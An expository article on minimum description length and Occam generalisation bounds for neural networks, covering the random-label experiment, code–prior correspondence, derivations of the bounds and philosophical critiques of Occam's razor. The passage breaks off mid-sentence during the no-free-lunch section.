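# Minimum description length and Occam bounds as explanations of why neural networks generalise

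## The puzzle, and the link between codes and probabilities

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model that gives the shortest total message, counting the bits that state the model and the bits that state the data once the reader has the model. An Occam bound is a theorem guaranteeing that a model with a short description, relative to the amount of training data, will do about as well on new data as it did in training. Researchers have applied both ideas to neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks do much better on new data than older theory led people to expect, and description length is one possible explanation.

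### Training error, test error and the gap

Take the task of naming the object in a photograph. Assume a source that produces pairs of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$ according to some fixed probability distribution. The training set consists of $n$ pairs from this source, each drawn independently of the others. A hypothesis $h$ is one fully specified predictor, such as a network with all its weights set. Its training error is the fraction of the training pairs it gets wrong:

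$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

The error of $h$ on new data, $R(h)$, is the probability that $h$ gets a new pair from the same source wrong. Computing $R(h)$ requires knowing the source, so practitioners estimate $R(h)$ by the test error, the fraction wrong on examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is $R(h) - \hat R(h)$.

If someone picks a hypothesis before looking at the data, the gap is small for the same reason that a thousand tosses of a fair coin give about half heads. This argument fails after training, because training selects a hypothesis for its low training error, and with enough hypotheses to choose from, some will fit the training set by luck. Classical learning theory therefore measures how rich the whole collection of available hypotheses is, and guarantees a small gap when the collection is small compared with $n$.

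### The random-label experiment

Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, so the classical guarantee is useless for them. Theorists had noticed the problem by 1996, according to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), but a 2016 experiment made it hard to ignore. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One classifier, a small version of the Inception network, had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. Without the usual measures against overfitting, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set.

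Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same method and settings. It again reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning. Networks could even fit the labels when the photographs were replaced with pure noise.

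The gap was 14.25 percentage points in the run on true labels and 90.22 in the run on random labels. A bound that holds for every data source and depends only on which hypotheses the architecture can express must give the same number for both runs. That number must be at least 90 to be true of the random-label run, which makes it useless for the true-label run. Zhang and colleagues made this point about two standard measures of richness, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. The latter is roughly a score for how well a hypothesis class can match coin-flip labels, so the experiment nearly measures it directly. They also proved that a two-layer network with only $2n+d$ weights can realise any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

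The classical account cannot explain this generalisation by appealing to techniques that reduce overfitting. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, used together, raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is a useful gain, but most of the generalisation was present without them.

So the explanation has to involve the particular hypothesis that training returned, the data, or both. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty copies of a convolutional network from different random starting weights, once on true CIFAR-10 labels and once on a fixed set of random ones. The copies that learned true labels largely agreed with each other on unseen images. Those that memorised the random labels agreed on the training images but disagreed elsewhere, more and more confidently as training went on. This is one small architecture on one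 dataset, but it fits the intuition that true labels lead the copies to a common rule, while random labels leave predictions outside the training set to depend on the starting weights. Expressing this idea of a common rule as a quantity requires a way to count the information in a hypothesis.

### A code is a prior

A code gives each item in a set its own string of 0s and 1s, a codeword. The code is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another. A reader can then decode a run of codewords without commas between them, since the end of each codeword is recognisable when it comes. Here is such a code for four hypotheses:

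| Hypothesis | Codeword | Length in bits | $2^{-\text{length}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The string 110010 can only mean C, A, B. The last column adds up to 1, and Kraft's inequality states that for a prefix-free code it can never add up to more:

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1,$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the codeword for $h$. To see why, toss a fair coin and write down the results as bits until they spell a codeword. The chance of spelling a particular codeword of length $L$ is $2^{-L}$. Since no codeword begins another, at most one of them can come up first, so these chances belong to mutually exclusive events and cannot sum to more than 1. The converse holds too: for any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths.

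The last column of the table is therefore a probability distribution over the hypotheses. If someone fixes it before seeing the training data, it is a prior. Going the other way, anyone who starts from a prior $P$ can build a code with lengths

$$L(h) = -\log_2 P(h),$$

rounded up to a whole bit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, labels this correspondence the most important observation of the whole tutorial. A hypothesis with prior probability 1/8 has a description length of 3 bits, and these are two ways of writing one fact. Nor does the choice of a prior commit anyone to the belief that A is more likely to be *true* than D. It can be pure bookkeeping, a decision about where to spend short codewords. But the budget is fixed. An even-handed code would give all four hypotheses 2 bits, and the code above pays for A's single bit by charging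 C and D three.

Replacing $\log_2$ with the natural logarithm gives the same lengths in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Theorems usually use nats, while file sizes are measured in bits.

The correspondence also gives a plain meaning to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Suppose hypotheses come from a distribution $Q$, but the code in use was built for $P$. The expected number of extra bits per hypothesis, compared with a code built for $Q$, is

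$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\log_2\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If $Q$ gives all four hypotheses equal probability, the code in the table uses 2.25 bits on average where 2 would do, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. If $Q$ puts all its probability on D, the best code needs no bits and the table's code uses 3, so the divergence is 3 bits, which is the description length of D. A hypothesis's description length is therefore the KL divergence when $Q$ puts all its probability on that hypothesis. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the second example makes the divergence infinite, because a code built only for D has no codeword for A.

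### The two-part code

MDL uses code lengths to choose a hypothesis $H$ for data $D$. In its simplest form it minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data given the hypothesis. If $H$ assigns probabilities to data, the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so a better fit means a shorter second part.

Fitting a polynomial to ten points is a small example. The points are at $x = 0, 1, \dots, 9$ and have heights 3, 4, 7, 10, 11, 13, 14, 18, 19, 20. The sender and the receiver both know the $x$-values and that heights are whole numbers from 0 to 31. Listing the heights directly takes 5 bits each, or 50 bits in all.

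The line $y = 2x + 3$ passes through five of the points and misses the other five by one. If the slope and intercept are also whole numbers from 0 to 31, describing the line takes 10 bits. We can then encode each point as 0 if it is on the line, 10 if it is one above and 11 if it is one below, so the data take $5 \times 1 + 5 \times 2 = 15$ bits.

A polynomial of degree nine can go through all ten points, leaving no misses to send. But exactly one polynomial of degree nine or less fits each possible list of ten heights, so there are $32^{10} = 2^{50}$ polynomials to choose from. A code that gives them all the same length needs 50 bits to send one. One more bit tells the receiver which kind of polynomial to expect.

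| | Line | Degree nine |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficients | 10 | 50 |
| Misses | 15 | 0 |
| Total bits | 26 | 51 |

MDL selects the line, even though the line slightly misses half the points. The other polynomial only restates the list of points, and it takes one bit more to encode than the list itself.

The toy code fixes the coefficients at five bits each, but in general their precision is part of the trade-off. More precise coefficients fit the data better but take more bits to state. For well-behaved statistical models, Grünwald gives a length of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter with $n$ data points, since precision much finer than $1/\sqrt{n}$ adds more bits to the description of the parameters than it saves in the description of the data.

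### Where the idea came from

Several people reached this idea more or less independently. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best way to sort objects into classes is the one that gives the shortest record of all their measurements, where the record includes the description of the classes. Boulton came to this through data compression, while Wallace wanted a proper Bayesian analysis. As Wallace recalled in *A Brief History of MML* (2003), they argued for weeks, did the mathematics separately, and found that they "had ended up at the same place". Their program found six species in a set of seal skulls, which matched expert opinion well, except that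 it confused two species and split some others by sex. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, applied the principle to time series, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit that paper with the name MDL. Later versions replace the two parts with a single code, such as a prequential code, which sends the data piece by piece and codes each piece with a model fitted to the earlier ones.

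### Random labels have no short description

The most general description language, following Solomonoff, consists of programs for a universal computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops, on a fixed computer of this kind. For example, a string of 2,500 repetitions of 0001 is 10,000 bits long, but one line of code can print it. Changing the computer alters the complexity of every object by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. However, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the constant may be large enough to matter when there is little data. In practice, people use restricted codes whose lengths they can compute.

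No description language is likely to shorten the record of 10,000 fair coin tosses by much. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and fewer than $2^{n-k}$ descriptions shorter than $n-k$ bits, so a code can shorten fewer than one string in $2^k$ by more than $k$ bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on random data is therefore below one in a million. This bound holds only for a code fixed before the tosses. Grünwald points out that anyone who has seen the results can design a code that gives the observed sequence the codeword 1.

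In the random-label experiment, the 50,000 labels are drawn at random from ten classes, so they contain $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10$, or about 166,000, bits. A network that reproduces all of them from the images is a description of them, so under any code for networks that was fixed before the labels were drawn, it almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits or more. This lower bound does not apply to the network that learned the true labels, which might have a far shorter description. Description length can therefore differ between two networks with the same architecture and the same number of weights.

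Only measurement can show whether it does differ. The naive measure, 32 bits per weight, gives about 53 million bits for either Inception network, over three hundred times the information in the labels. Description length can explain generalisation here only if someone finds much shorter descriptions of networks that work.

Even that would answer only half of the question. An Occam bound shows, by a short counting argument, that a trained network's generalisation gap is probably small if its description is short. It doesn't explain why training would find such a network. The same architecture can also produce bad networks. We can make one by adding many deliberately mislabelled photographs to the true training set and training until the network fits everything, which the results of Zhang and colleagues indicate is possible. The resulting network has zero error on the original training set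 but does badly on new images. It would get a perfect score in ordinary training, which uses only the original set, yet ordinary training finds a network that generalises better.

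## The Occam bound, derived step by step

The proof of the Occam bound starts with a single hypothesis chosen before seeing the data, then extends the result to every hypothesis that has a codeword.

### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose someone fixes $h$ before drawing the training set. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(h)$, and the training error is the fraction of wrong tosses out of $n$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this fraction comes out misleadingly low:

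$$\Pr\big[R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The randomness lies in the training set. $R(h)$ is a fixed number, though an unknown one. To get a limit that fails with probability at most $\delta$, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the last term is 0.005, or half a percentage point.

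A test set works on this principle because nobody used it to choose the network. The inequality does not cover a hypothesis that training selected using the same data. If each of a million hypotheses has a 5% chance of breaking its limit, on average 50,000 will.

### Dividing up the chance of failure

The remedy is to give each hypothesis a much smaller chance of failure, so that all the chances together still add up to $\delta$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes $\delta$ as a "confidence budget" to distribute among the hypotheses. A prior is a ready-made way of distributing it. Hypothesis $h$ gets the share $P(h)$, so its failure probability is $\delta P(h)$, and the inequality for a single hypothesis becomes

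$$\Pr\left[R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta P(h)}}{2n}}\,\right] \le \delta P(h).$$

Now use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The chance that any hypothesis at all breaks its limit is therefore at most

$$\sum_h \delta P(h) = \delta \sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le \delta.$$

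The last step is Kraft's inequality. Since $\ln(1/P(h)) = L(h)\ln 2$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with $L(h)$ in bits. This is the Occam bound. It holds for all hypotheses at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns.

With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a description of 800 bits limits the gap to about 0.068, and one of 8,000 bits limits it to about 0.215. At about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes, the limit reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous. The confidence level has little effect: lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the limit as much as adding 16 bits to the description. The number of hypotheses also has little effect. If a code gives all hypotheses the same length, making the collection a million times larger adds only 20 bits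 to each.

The codewords must be prefix-free, but ordinary computer files are not, since one file can be the beginning of another. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) fixes this by counting a file of $L$ bits as $L + 2\log_2 L + 1$ bits, which adds 27 bits to a file of 8,000. No extra bits are needed if the length is known in advance, as when a fixed architecture uses a fixed number of bits per weight.

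### Zero training error

A hypothesis that makes no training errors gets a better limit, by an even shorter proof, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out in two steps. Fix a hypothesis with true error $p$. The chance that it gets $n$ independent examples right is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. Define the threshold

$$\varepsilon_h = \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

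If $p$ is above the threshold, the chance of a perfect score is below $e^{-n\varepsilon_h} = \delta\, 2^{-L(h)}$. Summing over hypotheses and using Kraft's inequality again gives a total of at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis with zero training error satisfies

$$R(h) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This limit is about 0.092 instead of 0.215 for 8,000 bits, and about 0.009 instead of 0.068 for 800 bits. Halving it takes twice as much data, rather than the four times needed to halve the square-root limit.

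The difference comes from how much the training error can vary by chance, as Langford (2005) explains in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. For a fixed hypothesis with true error $p$, the training error has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every $p$, so it allows for the variation at $p = 1/2$. If a hypothesis has a true error of 10% and is tested on 1,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of zero training error below about two in a billion, but the actual chance is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$.

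A single inequality covers both cases and everything between them. Write $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ for the KL divergence, in nats, between a coin with bias $q$ and a coin with bias $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The chance that a hypothesis with true error $p$ has a training error of $q$ or less, for $q$ below $p$, is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)}$. Dividing up $\delta$ as before then gives, for every hypothesis whose true error exceeds its training error,

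$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big) \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The square-root form follows because $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2$, and the zero-error form because $\mathrm{kl}(0\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{1-p}$ is at least $p$. No neat formula gives the largest $R(h)$ that the inequality permits, but a computer finds it easily by bisection. For 8,000 bits, $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limits on the true error are:

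| Training error | Square-root form | Binary-KL form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 22.5% | 12.1% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 51.5% | 51.2% |

Most of the advantage is at low training error, which is where modern networks usually end up.

In the random-label experiment, the Inception network that memorised random labels almost certainly needs about 166,000 bits or more to describe. With 50,000 examples, the square-root limit on its gap is therefore at least 1.07, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The zero-error form would guarantee the 14.25% test error of the network that learned the true labels only if someone could describe that network in about 10,300 bits, or one bit for every 160 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the square-root limit is 19.

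### What the proof assumes

The bound requires the examples to be independent draws from one source, and it covers error only on new data from that same source. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in this setting. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so bounds for language models need a different argument.

The loss must also be bounded. The derivation above counts right and wrong answers, but Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1. For a loss between 0 and $B$, the square-root term is multiplied by $B$. The usual training loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, has no upper limit, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

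Finally, the code must be fixed before the data are seen. A code designed after the random-label run could give the resulting network a one-bit codeword, and the formula would then limit its gap to 0.6 percentage points, when the measured gap was 90. The proof fails at Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the failure probability $\delta P(h)$ not to depend on the sample. Someone can still pick the best of 1,000 codes after training, provided the codes were fixed in advance and the description includes 10 extra bits to state which one was used. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) accounts for its tuned compression settings in this way.

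The proof doesn't assume that the truth is simple. If the truth is complicated, the short hypotheses will probably all have high training error, and the bound will hold for them but be of little use. The prior doesn't have to be correct either, which is why Langford puts the word in quotation marks. A badly chosen prior gives the useful hypotheses long descriptions and therefore weak bounds, but the bounds still hold. Choosing a code is a separate and serious problem. The bound also holds for any training algorithm, whether it is gradient descent, exhaustive search or a procedure that deliberately picks the worst hypothesis available. The number of weights affects the bound only through the description length.

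The bound is only an upper limit on the gap, so a long description does not imply a large gap. For example, adding a million random weights that have no effect on the output makes a network's description much longer under a naive code but leaves its error unchanged.

Langford proved that the union bound is nearly tight in some cases. For any prior, he constructed a learning problem in which the chance that some hypothesis breaks its limit is at least $\delta - \delta^2$, or 4.75% when $\delta$ is 5%. (The limit here uses exact binomial probabilities instead of Hoeffding's inequality.) In his construction each hypothesis copies one bit of the input, and the bits are independent of each other given the label, so each hypothesis has a separate chance of breaking its limit. If all the hypotheses instead made identical predictions, they would all have the same training error and the same true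 error, and the limit for a single hypothesis would be enough. Neural networks are somewhere in between, since many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function and the union bound counts each one separately, which makes it looser. PAC-Bayes bounds, which replace the description length with a KL divergence, remove some of this looseness.

### Occam algorithms

The first theorem of this kind was about algorithms. In 1984 Valiant had defined an efficient learner for a class of rules as one that runs in polynomial time and, for any source of inputs and any rule in the class, returns a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its error is below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that such a learner exists whenever a polynomial-time method can find a nearly shortest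 hypothesis that agrees with all the observations. Allowing a nearly shortest hypothesis is important because finding the shortest one is often computationally hard.

Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, make "nearly shortest" precise. Let the inputs have $d$ bits and let the true rule have a description of $s$ bits. An Occam algorithm returns a hypothesis with no training errors and a length of at most

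$$L(h) \le (d\,s)^{\alpha}\, n^{\beta}, \qquad \alpha \ge 0,\quad 0 \le \beta < 1.$$

Putting this length into the zero-error form gives an error bound that shrinks roughly as $1/n^{1-\beta}$. The condition $\beta < 1$ is quite weak, but it excludes the lookup table, which stores each example in $d+1$ bits and answers arbitrarily on any other input. The table's length grows in proportion to $n$, so its error bound does not fall as $n$ grows.

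One of their examples shows how long a nearly shortest hypothesis can be. Suppose an example is positive exactly when five particular features, out of 1,000 yes-or-no features, have certain values. The algorithm lists every condition that all the positive examples meet, then repeatedly picks the one that rules out the most remaining negative examples. With 60,000 examples it needs at most 56 conditions, at 11 bits each. The resulting hypothesis is up to about ten times longer than necessary, but still short enough to limit the error to under 1%.

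The converse is partly true. In 1990 Board and Pitt proved that if a class of rules is PAC learnable and closed under exception lists, then an Occam algorithm exists for it. Closed under exception lists means that any rule in the class, corrected on a finite list of inputs, is still in the class, and that an efficient procedure can build the corrected version. Decision trees, Boolean circuits and computer programs all qualify. The Occam algorithm runs the PAC learner on examples drawn at random from the training set, with a target error rate that falls slowly as $n$ grows. The output will misclassify only a small share of the training set. Appending those exceptions gives a hypothesis that fits perfectly, and its length grows more slowly than $n$. In Board and Pitt's version the complexity of the output depended on $\delta$, which the original definition doesn't allow. *On the equivalence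 of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

This converse only concerns whether a compressing algorithm exists. A learner that generalises well may still return long hypotheses, so low test error does not show that a particular neural network has a short description.

### The bound and the MDL objective

When no short hypothesis fits the data perfectly, the "standard wisdom" is to balance training error against description length (Manoj and Srebro, 2023, *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*). Minimising the total code length and minimising the Occam bound both do this, but they can lead to different hypotheses.

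Take yes-or-no labels. After sending $h$, the sender has to point out which labels $h$ gets wrong, which takes about $n H(\hat R(h))$ bits, where $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. MDL therefore minimises $L(h) + nH(\hat R(h))$. Here are two hypotheses for 60,000 examples:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 800 bits | 8,000 bits |
| Training error | 10% | 6% |
| Bits to correct the labels | 28,140 | 19,647 |
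| Total code length | 28,940 | 27,647 |
| Occam limit on true error | 16.8% | 27.5% |

MDL selects B, while the square-root bound selects A. The binary-KL form also favours A, with a bound of 14.6% against 21.5% for B. At a training error of 10%, removing one error saves about 3.2 bits of corrections, so it improves the MDL score if it lengthens the description by less than that. At A's length, it improves the square-root bound only if it adds less than about 0.4 bits. A has the better guarantee, but it may not have the lower error on new data.

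The disagreement grows with the amount of data. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, study the family of objectives $\lambda L(h) + nH(\hat R(h))$. Ordinary MDL has $\lambda = 1$, while minimising the Occam bound roughly corresponds to a $\lambda$ that grows like $\sqrt n$. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004 that $\lambda = 1$ can be too small, so that MDL keeps choosing a worse hypothesis than the best short one however much data there is. Zhu and Srebro derived the exact worst-case error. If the best short hypothesis has error $q$, the error of MDL's choice can approach $1 - 2^{-H(q)}$, which is 27.8% for $q = 10\%$.

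The formula comes from a construction in which one input bit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a hypothesis that copies this bit has a short codeword. There is also an endless list of other bits that agree with the label less often, each with error $r$. Each of these matches all $n$ labels with probability $(1-r)^n$, so one of the first $(1-r)^{-n}$ or so probably matches them all by luck. Stating its position in the list takes about $n\log_2\frac{1}{1-r}$ bits. Correcting the errors of the good hypothesis takes $nH(0.1)$, or about $0.47n$ bits. Whenever $r$ is below 27.8%, the lucky bit gives the shorter message, and MDL selects it.

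The Occam bound holds in this example and ranks the hypotheses correctly. The lucky hypothesis has no training errors, but for $r$ near 27.8% its description takes about $0.47n$ bits. At that length, the binary-KL form of the bound gives an upper limit of almost exactly 27.8% on its error. The upper limit for the good hypothesis approaches 10% as $n$ grows.

The example depends on labels that do not fit the noise model behind the two-part code. In that model, each label is the best hypothesis's answer, flipped with a fixed probability regardless of the input. When the labels fit this model, ordinary MDL reaches the best error in the limit, although no single rate of convergence holds for every prior and source.

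## Which description language? The prior is a choice

The Occam bound holds for every code fixed in advance, including absurd ones. For example, before looking at any photographs, we could set the 1,649,402 weights of the small Inception network from the random-label experiment to random numbers and give the result the codeword 0. Every other network keeps its old codeword with a 1 in front. The new code is prefix-free, so the theorem applies, and with 50,000 examples it limits the random network's generalisation gap to 0.6 percentage points. This limit is correct but useless, because the network will get about 90% of both the training images and new images wrong.

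Now suppose the weights come from a network that someone trained last year on other photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The number of weights, the one-bit codeword and the limit on the gap are unchanged, but the guarantee is now useful. In both cases, the codeword is one bit long only because someone singled out this network before seeing the data, regardless of how complicated the network is.

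### A place on a list

A hypothesis's description length roughly corresponds to its place on a list. If the hypotheses are sorted from most to least probable under the prior, the first $k$ have a total probability of at most 1, so the $k$th has a probability of at most $1/k$ and needs at least $\log_2 k$ bits. Conversely, anyone can write a list in any order and give its $k$th entry the probability $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. These probabilities add up to 1, and the $k$th entry needs less than $2\log_2(k+1)$ bits before rounding. The millionth entry needs 40 bits, which limits its gap to 1.8 percentage points with 50,000 examples, and the proof doesn't depend on why the list is in that order.

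Critics have made this point for decades. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces it to Judea Pearl, who derived a guarantee for simple hypotheses in 1978 but added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". An arbitrary collection with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same result. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted the version that recommends simple models because simplicity is desirable in itself. But he rejected, as a general rule, the version that recommends the simpler of two models with equal training error because it will probably do better on new data. One of his reasons was that a small collection of complicated models gets the same guarantee as a small collection of simple ones.

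Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* turned the argument into a theorem aimed at the 1987 result of Blumer and colleagues. The theorem covers an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small collections of hypotheses with long descriptions and generalises for the same reason. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives an example in which the learner uses only programs whose serial numbers are prime. Most of these programs are very long, but there are few enough of them for the union bound to work, and a random set of programs with the same density would work equally well.

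Short descriptions do have the advantage of being scarce, so any set of hypotheses with short descriptions is small. A set of hypotheses with long descriptions is small only if someone selects a few in advance.

### What learning theory does justify

For Sterkenburg, the deeper problem is that the length of a single hypothesis depends on the language. Any hypothesis that is short in one language is long in some other. The VC dimension, which measures the richness of a whole class of hypotheses, doesn't depend on the language. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. It doesn't always match intuitions about simplicity. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable number, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are sets of inputs of any size for which some value of $\alpha$ separates the positive examples from the negative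 ones, however the inputs are labelled.

Sterkenburg concludes that learning theory justifies a preference for simple classes, not for simple individual hypotheses. This is little help with large neural networks, because the random-label experiment showed that VC dimension, which measures the complexity of a class, is useless for them. Description length can distinguish the network that learned true labels from the one that memorised random labels, but only relative to a description language that someone has to choose.

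The choice of description language seems to make the justification circular. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who grant in their standard textbook that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The philosopher John Norton goes further and treats appeals to simplicity as a stand-in for specific facts about the subject. On that view, a preference for short hypotheses works only where the truth is short in the chosen language.

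Sterkenburg replies that the preference for simplicity is a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe the truth is simple, because it can gain a lot and lose only a little. One example has a hundred nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If we treat the largest class as a single block, every hypothesis gets the same limit. If we base each hypothesis's limit on the smallest class that contains it, the limit is roughly halved for the 25th class and rises by only about 2% for the hundredth.

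The same bet is available for networks. At 32 bits per weight, every small Inception network takes about 53 million bits. Suppose the sender can send either the raw weights or a compressed file, with one extra bit to indicate which. This could save millions of bits if the network compresses well, and adds only one bit if it doesn't. The choice of compression method is still arbitrary, but almost any method is a better bet than none.

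The bound also helps people find out whether the bet succeeded. If the best short hypothesis has a high training error, its true error is probably high too, which is a reason to try another code. This supports using some preference for simplicity, but it doesn't favour any particular one. The argument applies to learners that explicitly trade training error against simplicity. Sterkenburg makes no claim about looser techniques such as stopping training early, and leaves the success of huge networks trained without an explicit simplicity penalty to later work.

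### The appeal to a universal computer

One way to make the choice of language seem less arbitrary is to use programs for a universal computer, so that the description length becomes the Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every hypothesis $h$,

$$K_U(h) \le K_V(h) + c_{UV}.$$

The constant is the length of a program that makes $U$ imitate $V$. Placing this program in front of the shortest $V$-program for $h$ gives a $U$-program for $h$. Since the imitation program doesn't depend on $h$, the same constant applies to every hypothesis.

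Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the constant is negligible because a program that translates between two languages would typically take kilobytes at most, while datasets can take terabytes. But the Occam bound compares the description length with the number of examples, not with their size in bytes. A 10-kilobyte translator is less than a ten-thousandth the size of the uncompressed CIFAR-10 training images, which take up about 154 megabytes. Yet its 80,000 bits on their own give a limit of 74 percentage points on the generalisation gap with 50,000 examples. With a billion independent examples, the limit would be half a point. Wilson's argument therefore works for datasets with very many examples, but not for one the size of CIFAR-10.

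The invariance theorem also doesn't rule out the absurd code from the start of this section. A computer could be built to print the random Inception network when its program is 0, and to strip off the first bit and behave like an ordinary computer when its program begins with 1. This computer is universal, and any hypothesis takes at most one bit more on it than on the ordinary computer, but the random network takes one bit instead of tens of millions. The theorem still holds, but the constant for converting this computer's programs into programs for the ordinary one is huge, because a program that makes the ordinary computer imitate this one has to contain the whole network.

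No one would use such a computer in practice. Python existed long before CIFAR-10, and its design doesn't favour any particular image classifier. That is a sensible reason to trust file sizes in Python more than the one-bit code, but it is a judgement about which languages are natural and doesn't follow from the invariance theorem. The constant also doesn't have to appear in the bound if, as Wilson does, we fix the language and the network architecture before seeing the data and count only the bits that depend on the data. The constant then measures how much the description length could differ in another language.

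The bound only needs an upper limit on $K(h)$, so it can be used even though no program can compute $K(h)$ in general. If a network fits in a file of 8,000 bits, including the overhead that makes the code prefix-free, then 8,000 is a valid number to put into the theorem. If an undiscovered program of 500 bits would do the same job, the bound is looser than it could be, but still true. Although a short file proves that a network has a short description, a long one may only mean that the compression method was poor.

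### No free lunch

A more radical objection is that no preference among hypotheses is better than any other. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen inputs right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs yes or no. For any unseen input, each labelling has a counterpart that differs from it only on that input. The learner gets the same training data from both, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. A learner that picks the shortest hypothesis that fits therefore has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs as one that picks the longest.

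The theorem is compatible with the Occam bound, because almost all of these labellings look random and no short hypothesis fits them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, proved a version that makes this explicit. They score a classifier $p$ by its cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(p)$, the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Guessing evenly among $C$ classes scores $\ln C$, and lower is better. If the $n$ labels are uniformly random, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier satisfies

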